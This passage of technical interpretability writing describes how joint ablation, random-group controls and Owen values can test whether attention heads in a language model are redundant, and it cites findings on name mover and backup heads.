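That evidence can come from joint ablation. Removing the whole group should reduce performance more than the separate removals combined, on a measure such as logit difference where the effects of independent heads add up. Random groups of the same size should show no such excess. Each member should also contribute to the group's effect. Adding an irrelevant head to a redundant group doesn't change the group's score, but that head's Owen value is 0 because it never changes performance. The test should use different prompts from any used to choose the group.

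Sharing a role doesn't establish that heads are substitutes for each other. Gong and colleagues found excess damage only when both the name movers and the eight backups were missing, not within either group. Grouping these heads by role would therefore leave the redundancy between the two groups, which would still lower both groups' LOO scores.
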